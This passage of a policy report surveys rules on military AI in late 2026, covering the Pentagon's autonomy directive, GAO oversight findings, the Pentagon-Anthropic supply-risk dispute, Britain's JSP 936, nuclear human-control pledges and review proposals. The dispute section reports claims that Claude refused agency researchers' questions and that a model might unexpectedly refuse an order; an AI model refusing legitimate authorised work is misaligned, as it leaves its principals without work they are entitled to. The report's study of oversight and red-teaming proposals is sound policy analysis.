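| Document ordered | Responsible officials | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised Directive 3000.09 | Secretary of defense | 3 September 2026 | No revised version had appeared publicly |
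| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | 3 September 2026 | Unclear |
| Standard methods for testing AI | Secretary of defense, through the head of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence | 3 October 2026 | Unclear |

The 2023 directive therefore still appears to be in force, three months after the deadline for replacing it. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) says the new version could radically change the American approach to AI in war. Tan would rather see the existing definitions updated than replaced. Either could happen, because NSPM-11 specifies little about the revision's content beyond respect for the chain of command and yearly reviews.

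The testing methods may never be fully public. Officials were to write them "at appropriate classification levels" and send them to the White House before publishing anything. The governance policy should follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules are in a 2025 budget office memo, M-25-21. They have their own category of high-impact AI with minimum safeguards, so a version of the 2024 approach could return. Until it does, the missile-warning tool is subject mainly to ordinary purchasing and safety rules and to the department's own AI principles.

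### The law on nuclear decisions

Congress had already put part of the nuclear ban into law. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A presidential memorandum can't repeal an act of Congress, so this policy survived NSPM-11.

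The act's principle of human action is narrower than the ban that Trump rescinded, because it covers only carrying out the president's order. The 2024 framework also protected the human role in informing the president. If a president ordered a launch because of a false warning, the system would comply with the act's principle as long as officers carried out the order themselves.

The act also states a policy without setting a procedure, so it doesn't require anyone to test an AI tool before it enters the warning system. Classified rules may require such tests, but there is little public law on machines that misinform the people in charge.

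### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine for choosing targets, without announcing it. Bloomberg News obtained the unclassified document, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's account. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as having a human in the loop, meaning that a person initiates each action. It also describes an expected shift to having a human on the loop, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems".

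The Pentagon replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the chapter describes a possible future and doesn't authorise anything now. An autonomous weapon would still need approval under Directive 3000.09. The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, and it expands the guidance on reducing civilian harm.

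The doctrine matters more for targeting software, which the directive doesn't cover. An officer who only watches while software starts an attack plan has much the same job as the Patriot crews had in 2003. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines on such systems but doesn't provide them. The newest public edition dates from 2018, so most people outside the armed forces can't check what the current one says.

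### Ten projects under review

*Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines how the Defense Department applies "Responsible AI". This is the department's name for the ethical principles it adopted in 2020 and the six tenets that followed in 2021. The tenets call for oversight, testing and monitoring, among other things.

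GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the fullest account of the answers:

| Subject | Answers from the ten offices |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
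| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Project requirements | 4 said that none matched the Responsible AI tenets |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up |

The three offices that didn't know about monitoring are the most worrying, because some faults appear only once a system is in use. The senior review would require a monitoring plan before an autonomous weapon is fielded, but other AI projects don't have to go through that review.

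Ten projects out of at least 378 can't show how common a problem is, as GAO cautions, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The survey also took place before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, which called for an "AI-first" force, so it provides little evidence of what that strategy changed.

By February 2026 the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council meant to help the services solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that during this gap, officials from four parts of the department had difficulties that more collaboration might have eased.

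By April 2026, the department had also finished only 35 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI. The tenets are only guidance for most software. Alissa Czyz, the director of the GAO review, told NPR, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day" (published by KJZZ as *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The plan matters more for autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 requires senior reviewers to verify that the AI is consistent with it, even though the plan was still unfinished.

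GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staff shortage. The department agreed but had done neither by 22 October.

The office responsible for this work, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, became the Super Intelligence Office on 18 November 2026, according to a department announcement carried by Soldier Systems Daily (2026). The announcement says the office's job is to put AI tools in the hands of troops "at speed and scale" and that existing programmes will continue, but it doesn't mention Responsible AI. Directive 3000.09 still requires the office to issue guidance on testing AI in weapons.

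The August 2025 change in the office's reporting line probably matters more. Its chief used to report to the deputy secretary of defense but now reports to the under secretary for research, who is also one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons before development. The under secretary is therefore responsible for spreading AI through the department and also helps decide whether a particular weapon should go ahead. The Navy's submarine safety programme deliberately separates those two jobs.

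### Can a supplier set limits?

Companies that supply AI can also restrict its use through their contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later asked them to allow use for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic offered to adapt its policies but refused two uses: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Anthropic's model, Claude, or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon.

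Talks broke down, and on 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk, which lets the department keep Anthropic's products out of defence contracts.

The government argues that a company shouldn't be able to veto lawful military operations. If an AI model refused a request during a battle, people could die. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes that a vendor may criticise the government or turn down its business, but that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for the forces that depend on it. The government had examples of Claude refusing to answer researchers' questions at one agency and of Anthropic saying that a possible operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department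 Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said that the most advanced current models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under both parties, supported the company in court. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they argued no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get it blacklisted. They also accused the Pentagon of finding reasons for a decision it had already made, because Hegseth announced the designation four days before he made the formal determination.

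Both sides in the dispute over Anthropic's supply-risk label argue that AI models are unpredictable. At a hearing described in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box", and she and another judge suggested that this could justify treating the model as a risk. Anthropic gives the same reason for keeping the model out of autonomous weapons. The two arguments are compatible, because a model that might unexpectedly refuse an order might also unexpectedly attack the wrong target.

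A supplier's limits are a fragile safeguard, because the company can change them and the department can buy from a competitor that has none. The company is also unelected. But "all lawful purposes" is not a safety standard, since US law allows autonomous weapons and a lawful use can still be reckless. Officials are supposed to decide in the senior review whether a model is reliable enough for a weapon, and the case for leaving that decision to the government would be stronger if the public could see that the review works.

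The courts have split, partly because Hegseth used two different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on one of them. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found that the designation broke the statute and unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out.

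On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority read the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, as not requiring malicious intent by the supplier, while the dissenting judge thought it did. The majority also found that the designation resulted from the failed negotiations and not from Anthropic's public statements.

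That designation remains in force, so defence contractors may have to report their use of Claude and stop using it on some government work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

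Winning would not restore Anthropic's limits. NSPM-11 tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on. It also tells them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it allows waivers of up to a year. A supplier could still refuse to sell to the Pentagon, but if it did sell a model, it would struggle to limit how the Pentagon used it.

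## What do other governments and international agreements require?

Few governments publish what their armed forces have to do before using AI. Britain does, in a detailed directive that covers far more software than the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. In most international agreements on military AI, governments promise outcomes, such as keeping people in control of nuclear weapons, but don't set a test that a system has to pass before it is used.

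### Britain's directive on dependable AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, applies to almost any defence project that contains AI. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Its examples include software that recognises objects in surveillance images, proposes courses of action or plans logistics. Common office tools are exempt if their outputs pose little risk.

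Britain's JSP 936 has no list of forbidden uses. The Ministry of Defence reasons that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, so careful design could make most ideas acceptable. The American framework of 2024 ruled out some uses however well engineers built the system. The British approach is more flexible, but a team that wants to build something dangerous can always argue that careful design will make it acceptable.

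Each major organisation within the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and all of them have now done so, according to UK Defence Journal. The officer checks that projects have proper assurance. When a system passes from its developers to its users, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. Each organisation's board also sends the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, an annual statement of assurance backed by evidence that auditors can check.

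A project team assesses the ethical risk at the start and again whenever the project changes materially. Impact and likelihood together give one of five ratings, which determines who has to approve the project:

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical | The second permanent under-secretary or, exceptionally, ministers |
| Severe | Someone above the individual organisation |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
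| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which may delegate the decision |

The rating depends on the residual risk, assuming that the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". This is the directive's main weakness for catastrophic risks, because a team that is more optimistic about its safeguards can get a lower rating, and a more junior person then checks its assumptions. The missile-warning tool would be rated critical without safeguards. If the team assumes that the radar check and the operator work as intended, the rating might fall to moderate, and the organisation could approve the tool itself.

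Extra scrutiny may prevent this. The ministry gives special attention to novel or contentious uses of AI and to AI that contributes to physical force, and teams must refer the riskiest cases to its central AI unit. The warning tool might well count as contentious.

The directive distinguishes requirements ("must") from recommendations ("should"). Anyone who uses AI to produce a document must say so in the document, which is close to the disclosure that Shanahan wants for nuclear planning. Teams must define the conditions in which the AI will operate, limit its behaviour, and demonstrate its performance with a level of confidence that matches the risk. But when software advises an operator, the directive only recommends finding alternative sources of information, which is odd for such an important safeguard.

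Teams must also halt development or deployment safely if "catastrophic risks are present". Any tool that feeds a nuclear warning system carries some risk of catastrophe, so the ministry still has to decide how much risk to accept. Outsiders can't see how it would decide, because the detailed toolkit for assessing risks isn't public. The ministry describes JSP 936 as an "ideal end state", and lets teams that can't yet comply plan how they will.

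### Is Britain changing its policy on targeting?

British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In late May 2026, the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that defence ministers were re-examining whether people must always choose the targets. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said that Britain needed to be able to take people out of the loop when required, and that this was consistent with existing policy. His claim is plausible, because a commander who chooses only the area and time of an attack might count as "context-appropriate" involvement.

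The UK's official position was still the same in early December. According to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that weapons which select and engage targets must provide for human involvement. The government's review of the regulations for uncrewed and autonomous systems, launched in February, could still change the details.

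The Digital Targeting Web may matter more in practice. Parliament's science and technology office describes it as a decision-support system that will connect sensors and commanders to weapons across the armed forces (POST, 2026). The government promised a basic version in 2026 and the full web in 2027. People would still decide on strikes, but they would do so much faster.

One of the project's principles is that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". UK Defence Journal reports that researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, think this misunderstands what safeguards are for, because every check adds a step. Checks on an individual strike do add steps, but some checks can happen earlier. If lawyers and testers have already agreed which kinds of target the software may propose in a particular area, an officer has less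 to verify during a battle.

The remaining checks depend partly on staffing. The institute's researchers mention a European general who wanted to identify 3,000 targets a day. Spending ten minutes on each target would take 500 hours of work a day, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Spending 20 seconds on each would take about two people. An army can have both speed and a real check if it trains enough people.

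### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, is the main treaty rule that requires states to review new weapons before fielding them. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. About 175 states have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel, India and Pakistan have not, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own rules.

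Few states are known to review weapons as the article requires. Published counts have usually found that about 20 states or fewer have a review procedure. Others may review weapons in secret or rely on the selling country's review, but nobody can check, because the article doesn't prescribe a method or require states to publish their findings.

It is also unclear whether Article 36 covers decision-support systems. Some lawyers consider targeting software a "means or method of warfare" because it shapes who gets attacked, while others consider it office equipment. The case for covering software that only warns of missiles is even weaker. When Britain and France joined the protocol, they declared that its new rules apply only to conventional weapons, so they could argue that it doesn't cover nuclear command software at all.

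An Article 36 review, like the American legal review, doesn't measure the risk of starting a war. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. According to the Financial Times, the Latvian military discussed one theory that the drones were aiming at a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by themselves. Reviewers would ask whether such a drone can tell a fuel depot from a block of flats, so a drone that recognises depots perfectly might pass even though it could hit a depot in the wrong country.

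Latvia and Ukraine are friendly, so the strike didn't lead to fighting. A Russian drone making the same mistake would be far more dangerous. To estimate that danger, reviewers would need to know how often jamming pushes drones across a border, what is on the other side, and how the other government would respond. Article 36 doesn't require them to consider any of this. An unarmed underwater drone that follows a rival's missile submarines might not need a legal review, even though it could make the rival fear a first strike.

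### China, Russia and Israel

China has joined Additional Protocol I and told other governments that national weapon reviews have some value, but it has not published anything comparable to JSP 936 or Directive 3000.09. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by themselves. A weapon would need all five features to be banned, so an army could avoid the ban by fitting an off switch.

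Chinese experts discuss the risks openly. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai researcher who warns that opaque AI in nuclear control systems could make people doubt the system's decisions in an emergency. His warning is not evidence that China's armed forces test for this problem.

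Russia is also a party to the protocol, and in 2022 its defence ministry adopted a policy on weapons that use AI. Little is public about how anyone applies the policy. The drone that chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia went into service with a cheap consumer computer on board, and outsiders can't tell whether reviewers approved that design or nobody reviewed it.

Israel isn't bound by Article 36. Its military has said that its targeting software only assists analysts, who must independently check that each target is lawful. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) cites reports from Gaza of officers spending only 20 seconds on a target that an algorithm had identified. If those reports are accurate, the officers had too little time to do the required check. A published procedure is therefore only weak evidence of what happens in a war.

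### Promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons

France, Britain and the United States made the broadest nuclear promise, in a working paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The word "informing" extends the commitment to software that warns or advises a president. The United States has since cancelled its domestic version of this commitment along with the rest of the 2024 framework.

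On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement was significant because China joined it, but it covers only the decision, not the warnings and advice that inform it.

In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, a paper for the European Leadership Network, Saltini (2025) found no similar statement from Russia, although Russian experts agree that human judgement will remain central. Saltini adds that there is no simple way to verify such promises. An inspector could watch an officer turn a key but couldn't see whether the officer had any real basis for refusing. A software update could also remove the officer's role the next day.

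States also give up little by making these promises, since few seem to want a machine that can order a launch. The promises are still useful because an official who objects to a reckless project can point to the head of state's public commitment, and a government that wants to abandon that commitment has to explain why.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement included this. China's account referred more generally to keeping AI under human control. Bessent's version would be much broader than the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons, but neither side can hold the other to it without a written text.

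### The United Nations and the REAIM summits

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It calls for human control over these systems and over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the 2024 promise, it covers the systems that inform a decision. More than 100 states voted for it, but the United States and Russia were among those that voted against. The resolution isn't binding and has no inspection system.

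The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits cover military AI in general, including decision support. About 60 countries, but not China, endorsed the 2024 summit's non-binding *Blueprint for Action*. Saltini notes that its language on nuclear weapons was similar to that of the French, British and American paper. Support fell at the next summit, in Spain in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and that neither the United States nor China did.

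A Global Commission that grew out of the first summit published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. The report mainly argues that armed forces should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start and maintain them throughout its life, instead of relying on a check at the end. JSP 936 already calls for something similar. The report is a reasonable starting point for a government with no rules of its own, but its advice is not binding.

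### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. An expert group with a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025) adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed starting treaty negotiations.

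That proposal failed, and on 21 November 2026 the convention's members instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the final text uses a weaker verb than "negotiate" because some delegations objected to that word. The Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity, but Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible.

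Many states support binding rules. In October 2026, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. At talks in Geneva, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention under which the talks were held has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

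Supporters could write a treaty outside the Geneva talks by majority vote, as others did for landmines in 1997. They would get clear rules much sooner, and might make some weapons disreputable even among states that didn't join. But the treaty wouldn't bind the countries that build the most advanced weapons unless they chose to join. Continuing in Geneva keeps those countries in the negotiations but lets them decide how fast the talks move. Their participation matters a lot for reducing catastrophic risk, because a war between major powers would involve the states that are now objecting.

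Even a binding treaty would leave out many military uses of AI, because the talks concern only weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. They don't cover missile-warning software, software that recommends targets, or tools that brief a president.

| Instrument | Duty before fielding | Binding? | Can outsiders verify it? | Reaches decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 | Assess the risk, test the system and get approval | On ministry staff only | No, though the ministry publishes some progress reports | Yes |
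| Article 36 | Check that the weapon is lawful | Yes, for members | No | Disputed |
| French, British and American nuclear promise | No set procedure | No | No | Yes, if it is critical to informing a nuclear decision |
| US-China statement, 2024 | None | No | No | No |
| US-China talks, November 2026 | None | No | No | Perhaps, on Bessent's account |
| UN resolution on nuclear command | No set procedure | No | No | Yes, within nuclear command systems |
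| REAIM documents | No set procedure | No | No | Yes |
| Geneva process | None yet | Undecided | Undecided | No |

### Proposals for nuclear states

Su and colleagues think the phrase "human control" hides disagreements. One government may mean a human in the loop and another a human on the loop, and states have yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight. SIPRI's researchers therefore want governments to define oversight for each nuclear function. For the missile-warning tool, governments would define it separately for detecting an object, classifying it as a missile, confirming the classification and alerting a leader.

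They also suggest that nuclear states identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising. Two rivals might agree, for example, not to use software that merges all its sensor data and hides the original readings from officers. Such an agreement would be hard to verify, but each side would at least learn what the other fears. Principles on accountability and reliability testing would follow, backed by technical safety standards.

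SIPRI's non-binding proposals would cover decision support. SIPRI favours small, achievable steps and recommends REAIM as one forum for them. That recommendation is weaker now that the United States and China have declined to sign the 2026 declaration. Direct talks between nuclear states, which SIPRI also suggests, now look more promising.

A government can start without any agreement by examining its own systems. Saltini identifies three things that determine how risky an AI tool is in or near nuclear command, and they work as a short checklist for self-assessment:

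- **The model.** Older rule-based software is reliable when its inputs are predictable. Deep learning copes with more varied data, but it can be confidently wrong and is hard to explain.
- **Its place in the system.** A tool can affect nuclear decisions from outside the command network, for example by supplying the intelligence that officers use.
- **Human control and backups.** The assessors ask who can overrule the tool, and whether anything still works if it fails.

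By these measures too, a simple program that checks one sensor for faults does much better than a deep-learning tool that combines all the warning data. The checklist covers decision-support systems, but it is voluntary and a government can keep its answers secret, so rivals would gain no assurance from it. It also has no pass mark, so two governments could give the same answers about the same tool and reach opposite decisions. Saltini wants governments to set thresholds for how far they will integrate AI, and asks the European Union to fund research into which uses are too risky.

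## How would review and approval have to change?

Pentagon reviewers usually judge each AI system separately and at a single point in time, approving it or sending it back based on its design and test results. This approach suits a torpedo, which will be much the same in ten years, but it works poorly for AI because suppliers may change the software every few months, several tools may share one model, and some of the most dangerous tools never fire anything. A Senate committee has written a partial remedy into a bill that Congress may take up within days, and researchers and a retired general have proposed others.

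### What today's reviews miss

Suppose the Army buys a drone, a program that proposes targets and another that summarises intelligence, all using the same commercial model. Three teams could assess them competently and still miss the main danger, that the model mistakes one kind of vehicle for another in all three. The summary would then seem to confirm the proposed target, and the drone's software would misidentify it in the same way. Only the drone might need senior review, since Directive 3000.09 covers weapons but not software that just advises people.

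An approval can also stay in force after the approved system has changed. Only a "substantial" change requires a new review, and the office that made the change will often be the first to judge whether it is substantial.

A weapon can go from semi-autonomous to autonomous without new software. Tan points out that some drones can carry out a whole mission alone and are semi-autonomous only because doctrine requires an operator to approve each strike. In a 2023 interview, the chief executive of the arms maker Anduril described its Altius drones as working this way. If commanders dropped the approval step during a war, such drones would need senior review for the first time, but thousands might already be in service and the pressure for a waiver would be intense. It would be wiser to review them at the start in the most autonomous mode they have.

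Reviewers consider an enemy who jams signals or puts out decoys, but they don't have to consider what a rival government would do on learning that the system exists, such as putting its missiles on higher alert.

### Sorting systems by the worst they could do

Shanahan, in *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems*, sorts military AI into five levels, building on a model by R. S. Panwar, a retired Indian general:

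| Level | Kind of system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons with excessive risk | AI that replaces human judgement in launching nuclear weapons |
| 2 | High-risk weapons | A self-contained lethal weapon that is fully autonomous |
| 3 | Medium-risk weapons | A purely defensive autonomous system |
| 4 | Critical decision support | A generative model that plans attacks |
| 5 | Non-critical decision support | Personnel or finance software |

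Level 1 covers systems that most states think nobody should use, or perhaps even develop. The other levels all require testing, and Level 2 has the strictest safeguards among them.

Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, defends the existing reviews. He writes that weapons receive a degree of scrutiny that "would surprise most observers outside of the military", with lawyers involved throughout. But he could find no formal system in the United States or elsewhere for managing the risks specific to military AI. His defence is also strongest for weapons, the part of the problem that present rules already cover.

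A gun that defends a base would be at Level 3 and the missile-warning tool at Level 4, where Shanahan thinks commanders might tolerate more risk. Yet the gun's worst mistake would probably be shooting down an aircraft, while the tool's could help to start a nuclear war. The levels put the two systems in the wrong order because Shanahan first asks whether a system is a weapon and only then how much harm it could do.

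Reviewers would fix this by reversing the two questions and starting with the worst credible outcome if the system gave a wrong answer at a bad moment and someone acted on it. If that outcome included nuclear use, war between major powers or mass civilian death, the system would get the strictest review, whether or not it was a weapon. Reviewers would ignore the system's safeguards at this stage, whereas teams that follow Britain's JSP 936 take them into account.

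One can imagine a way for almost any software to lead to nuclear war. A tool that orders the wrong spare parts might ground a bomber squadron, which might tempt an enemy to attack. To keep the top tier small, reviewers could ask whether an error would reach someone able to order an attack before anyone would normally discover it. Mechanics would notice the wrong parts within days, but a false missile warning could reach a president within minutes, and a bad intelligence summary might go uncorrected for a whole crisis.

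### Is targeting software a weapon?

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that Pentagon officials think too narrowly when they picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile. Drones increasingly receive their orders from software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and chooses which weapons to use. CSIS wants the revised Directive 3000.09 to define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that only commands the weapons.

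Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone and coordinates them through battlefield software called Delta. People still make the decisions to attack, but CSIS expects software of this kind to take over more of those decisions. An army organised in the same way could carefully review every type of drone without ever reviewing the software that directs them all. Under the CSIS definition, that software would need its own senior review once it could attack without a person's approval.

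However, the definition has a large gap. If an officer has to approve each target, the software doesn't select and engage targets by itself, so it is exempt from review no matter how little the officer checks. CSIS also writes that review would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader than its own definition and might include a weather model that helps to plan a raid. Sorting systems by their worst possible outcome would handle both cases better, because it doesn't depend on whether an officer approves each target.

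CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and wants American forces to experiment with autonomy in training exercises now.

Tan worries about a smaller part of the definition, the "specific target group" that an operator may assign to a semi-autonomous drone. Suppose a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one, they are choosing targets without an operator, yet the semi-autonomous label exempts them from senior review. The Pentagon could close this gap by ruling that the operator's selection expires once the group breaks up.

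Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) would cover weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets on their own, whereas the directive says "select and engage". Read literally, the bill would include homing missiles that have been in service for decades, because they engage a target without further help after a pilot has picked it. The wording could therefore cover thousands of existing missiles but still miss the software that CSIS is worried about, because a program that only recommends targets isn't a weapon system.

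### A separate assessment for nuclear command

None of these definitions would cover a missile-warning tool. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a dedicated assessment for AI used in the nuclear command system (NC3), which has more than 200 components, and in maintaining the warhead stockpile. Oversight would be strictest where a failure could directly affect escalation or deterrence. A model of how warheads age would get a lighter review, though it could still leak secrets.

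The assessment would have three main parts. Testers would measure how often the AI makes things up on data like the data it would process in service, because public tests don't contain secret military information. They would also watch how operators use it when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. Red teams would then attack the AI and its operators together, for example by tampering with the AI's training data.

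The proposal's best idea is to test operators when they are tired. The West Point cadets seldom followed wrong AI advice in a study, but a missile-warning crew may have to judge an alarm near the end of a night shift.

Five bodies would write the assessment: Strategic Command, the Pentagon's policy office, its nuclear deterrence office, its research agency DARPA, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would then carry it out. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the senior body that approves trade-offs in nuclear modernisation. The council currently has no members who specialise in AI.

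The proposal doesn't set a standard that a tool must meet or name anyone who could reject a tool. The two organisations that would run the assessment also have reasons to want a tool to pass. Strategic Command would use the tools, and the AI office is responsible for getting AI to the troops quickly. They know enough to run the tests, but someone else should decide whether a tool has passed.

### What the Senate committee wants

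Congress passes a defence authorisation act almost every year, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's version for 2027 is *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Its rules on autonomous weapons and military AI largely follow the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the text largely endorses autonomous weapons and would make it policy to "maximize uses" of the technology.

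The committee's bill would ban lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", which is close to what Directive 3000.09 already requires. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) therefore overstates the ban. The important change is to make this requirement law, so a defense secretary could no longer remove it by rewriting a directive.

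The Coons-Reed version of the review differs from the current one in several ways:

| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before development | Three senior officials | The under secretary for research and engineering |
| Approval before fielding | Three senior officials | The same under secretary, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| AI that isn't a weapon | Not covered | Covered, but an exemption may remove it |
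| How long approval lasts | No fixed limit | Three years |
| After a change | New review if the change is substantial | A "substantially similar variant" keeps its approval |
| What officials can waive | Both senior reviews | The updated legal review |

The expiry date is a clear improvement. Weapons approved or exempted under the old rules would also need verification under the new ones. But a supplier could release many versions of a model in three years, and the bill doesn't say how different a version has to be before it stops being "substantially similar".

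The Coons-Reed bill would reduce three approvals to one, which is a step backwards. At present any of the three officials can block a weapon, including the under secretary for policy, who is best placed to ask how a rival government might react. The bill would leave the policy office without a vote and let the under secretary for research decide alone, though that official is also in charge of the office that spreads AI through the department.

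The bill is unclear about which other software it covers. It requires reviews of any "artificial intelligence capability", which seems to include the missile-warning tool. But its list of exempt "autonomous weapon systems" includes systems "that are not weapon systems", which is contradictory. If courts or Pentagon lawyers took this to exempt advisory software, the bill would do much less to prevent a catastrophe. The bill also exempts cyber tools "reasonably judged to be non-lethal", although a program that shut down a city's water supply could kill people even if nobody designed it to kill.

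Both bills divide AI software into two risk levels. The higher level includes software that uses private personal data and software whose failure would severely affect its mission. A medical records program and a program that advises on nuclear warnings could therefore have the same rating. The only extra step the Coons-Reed bill specifies for the higher level is a privacy assessment.

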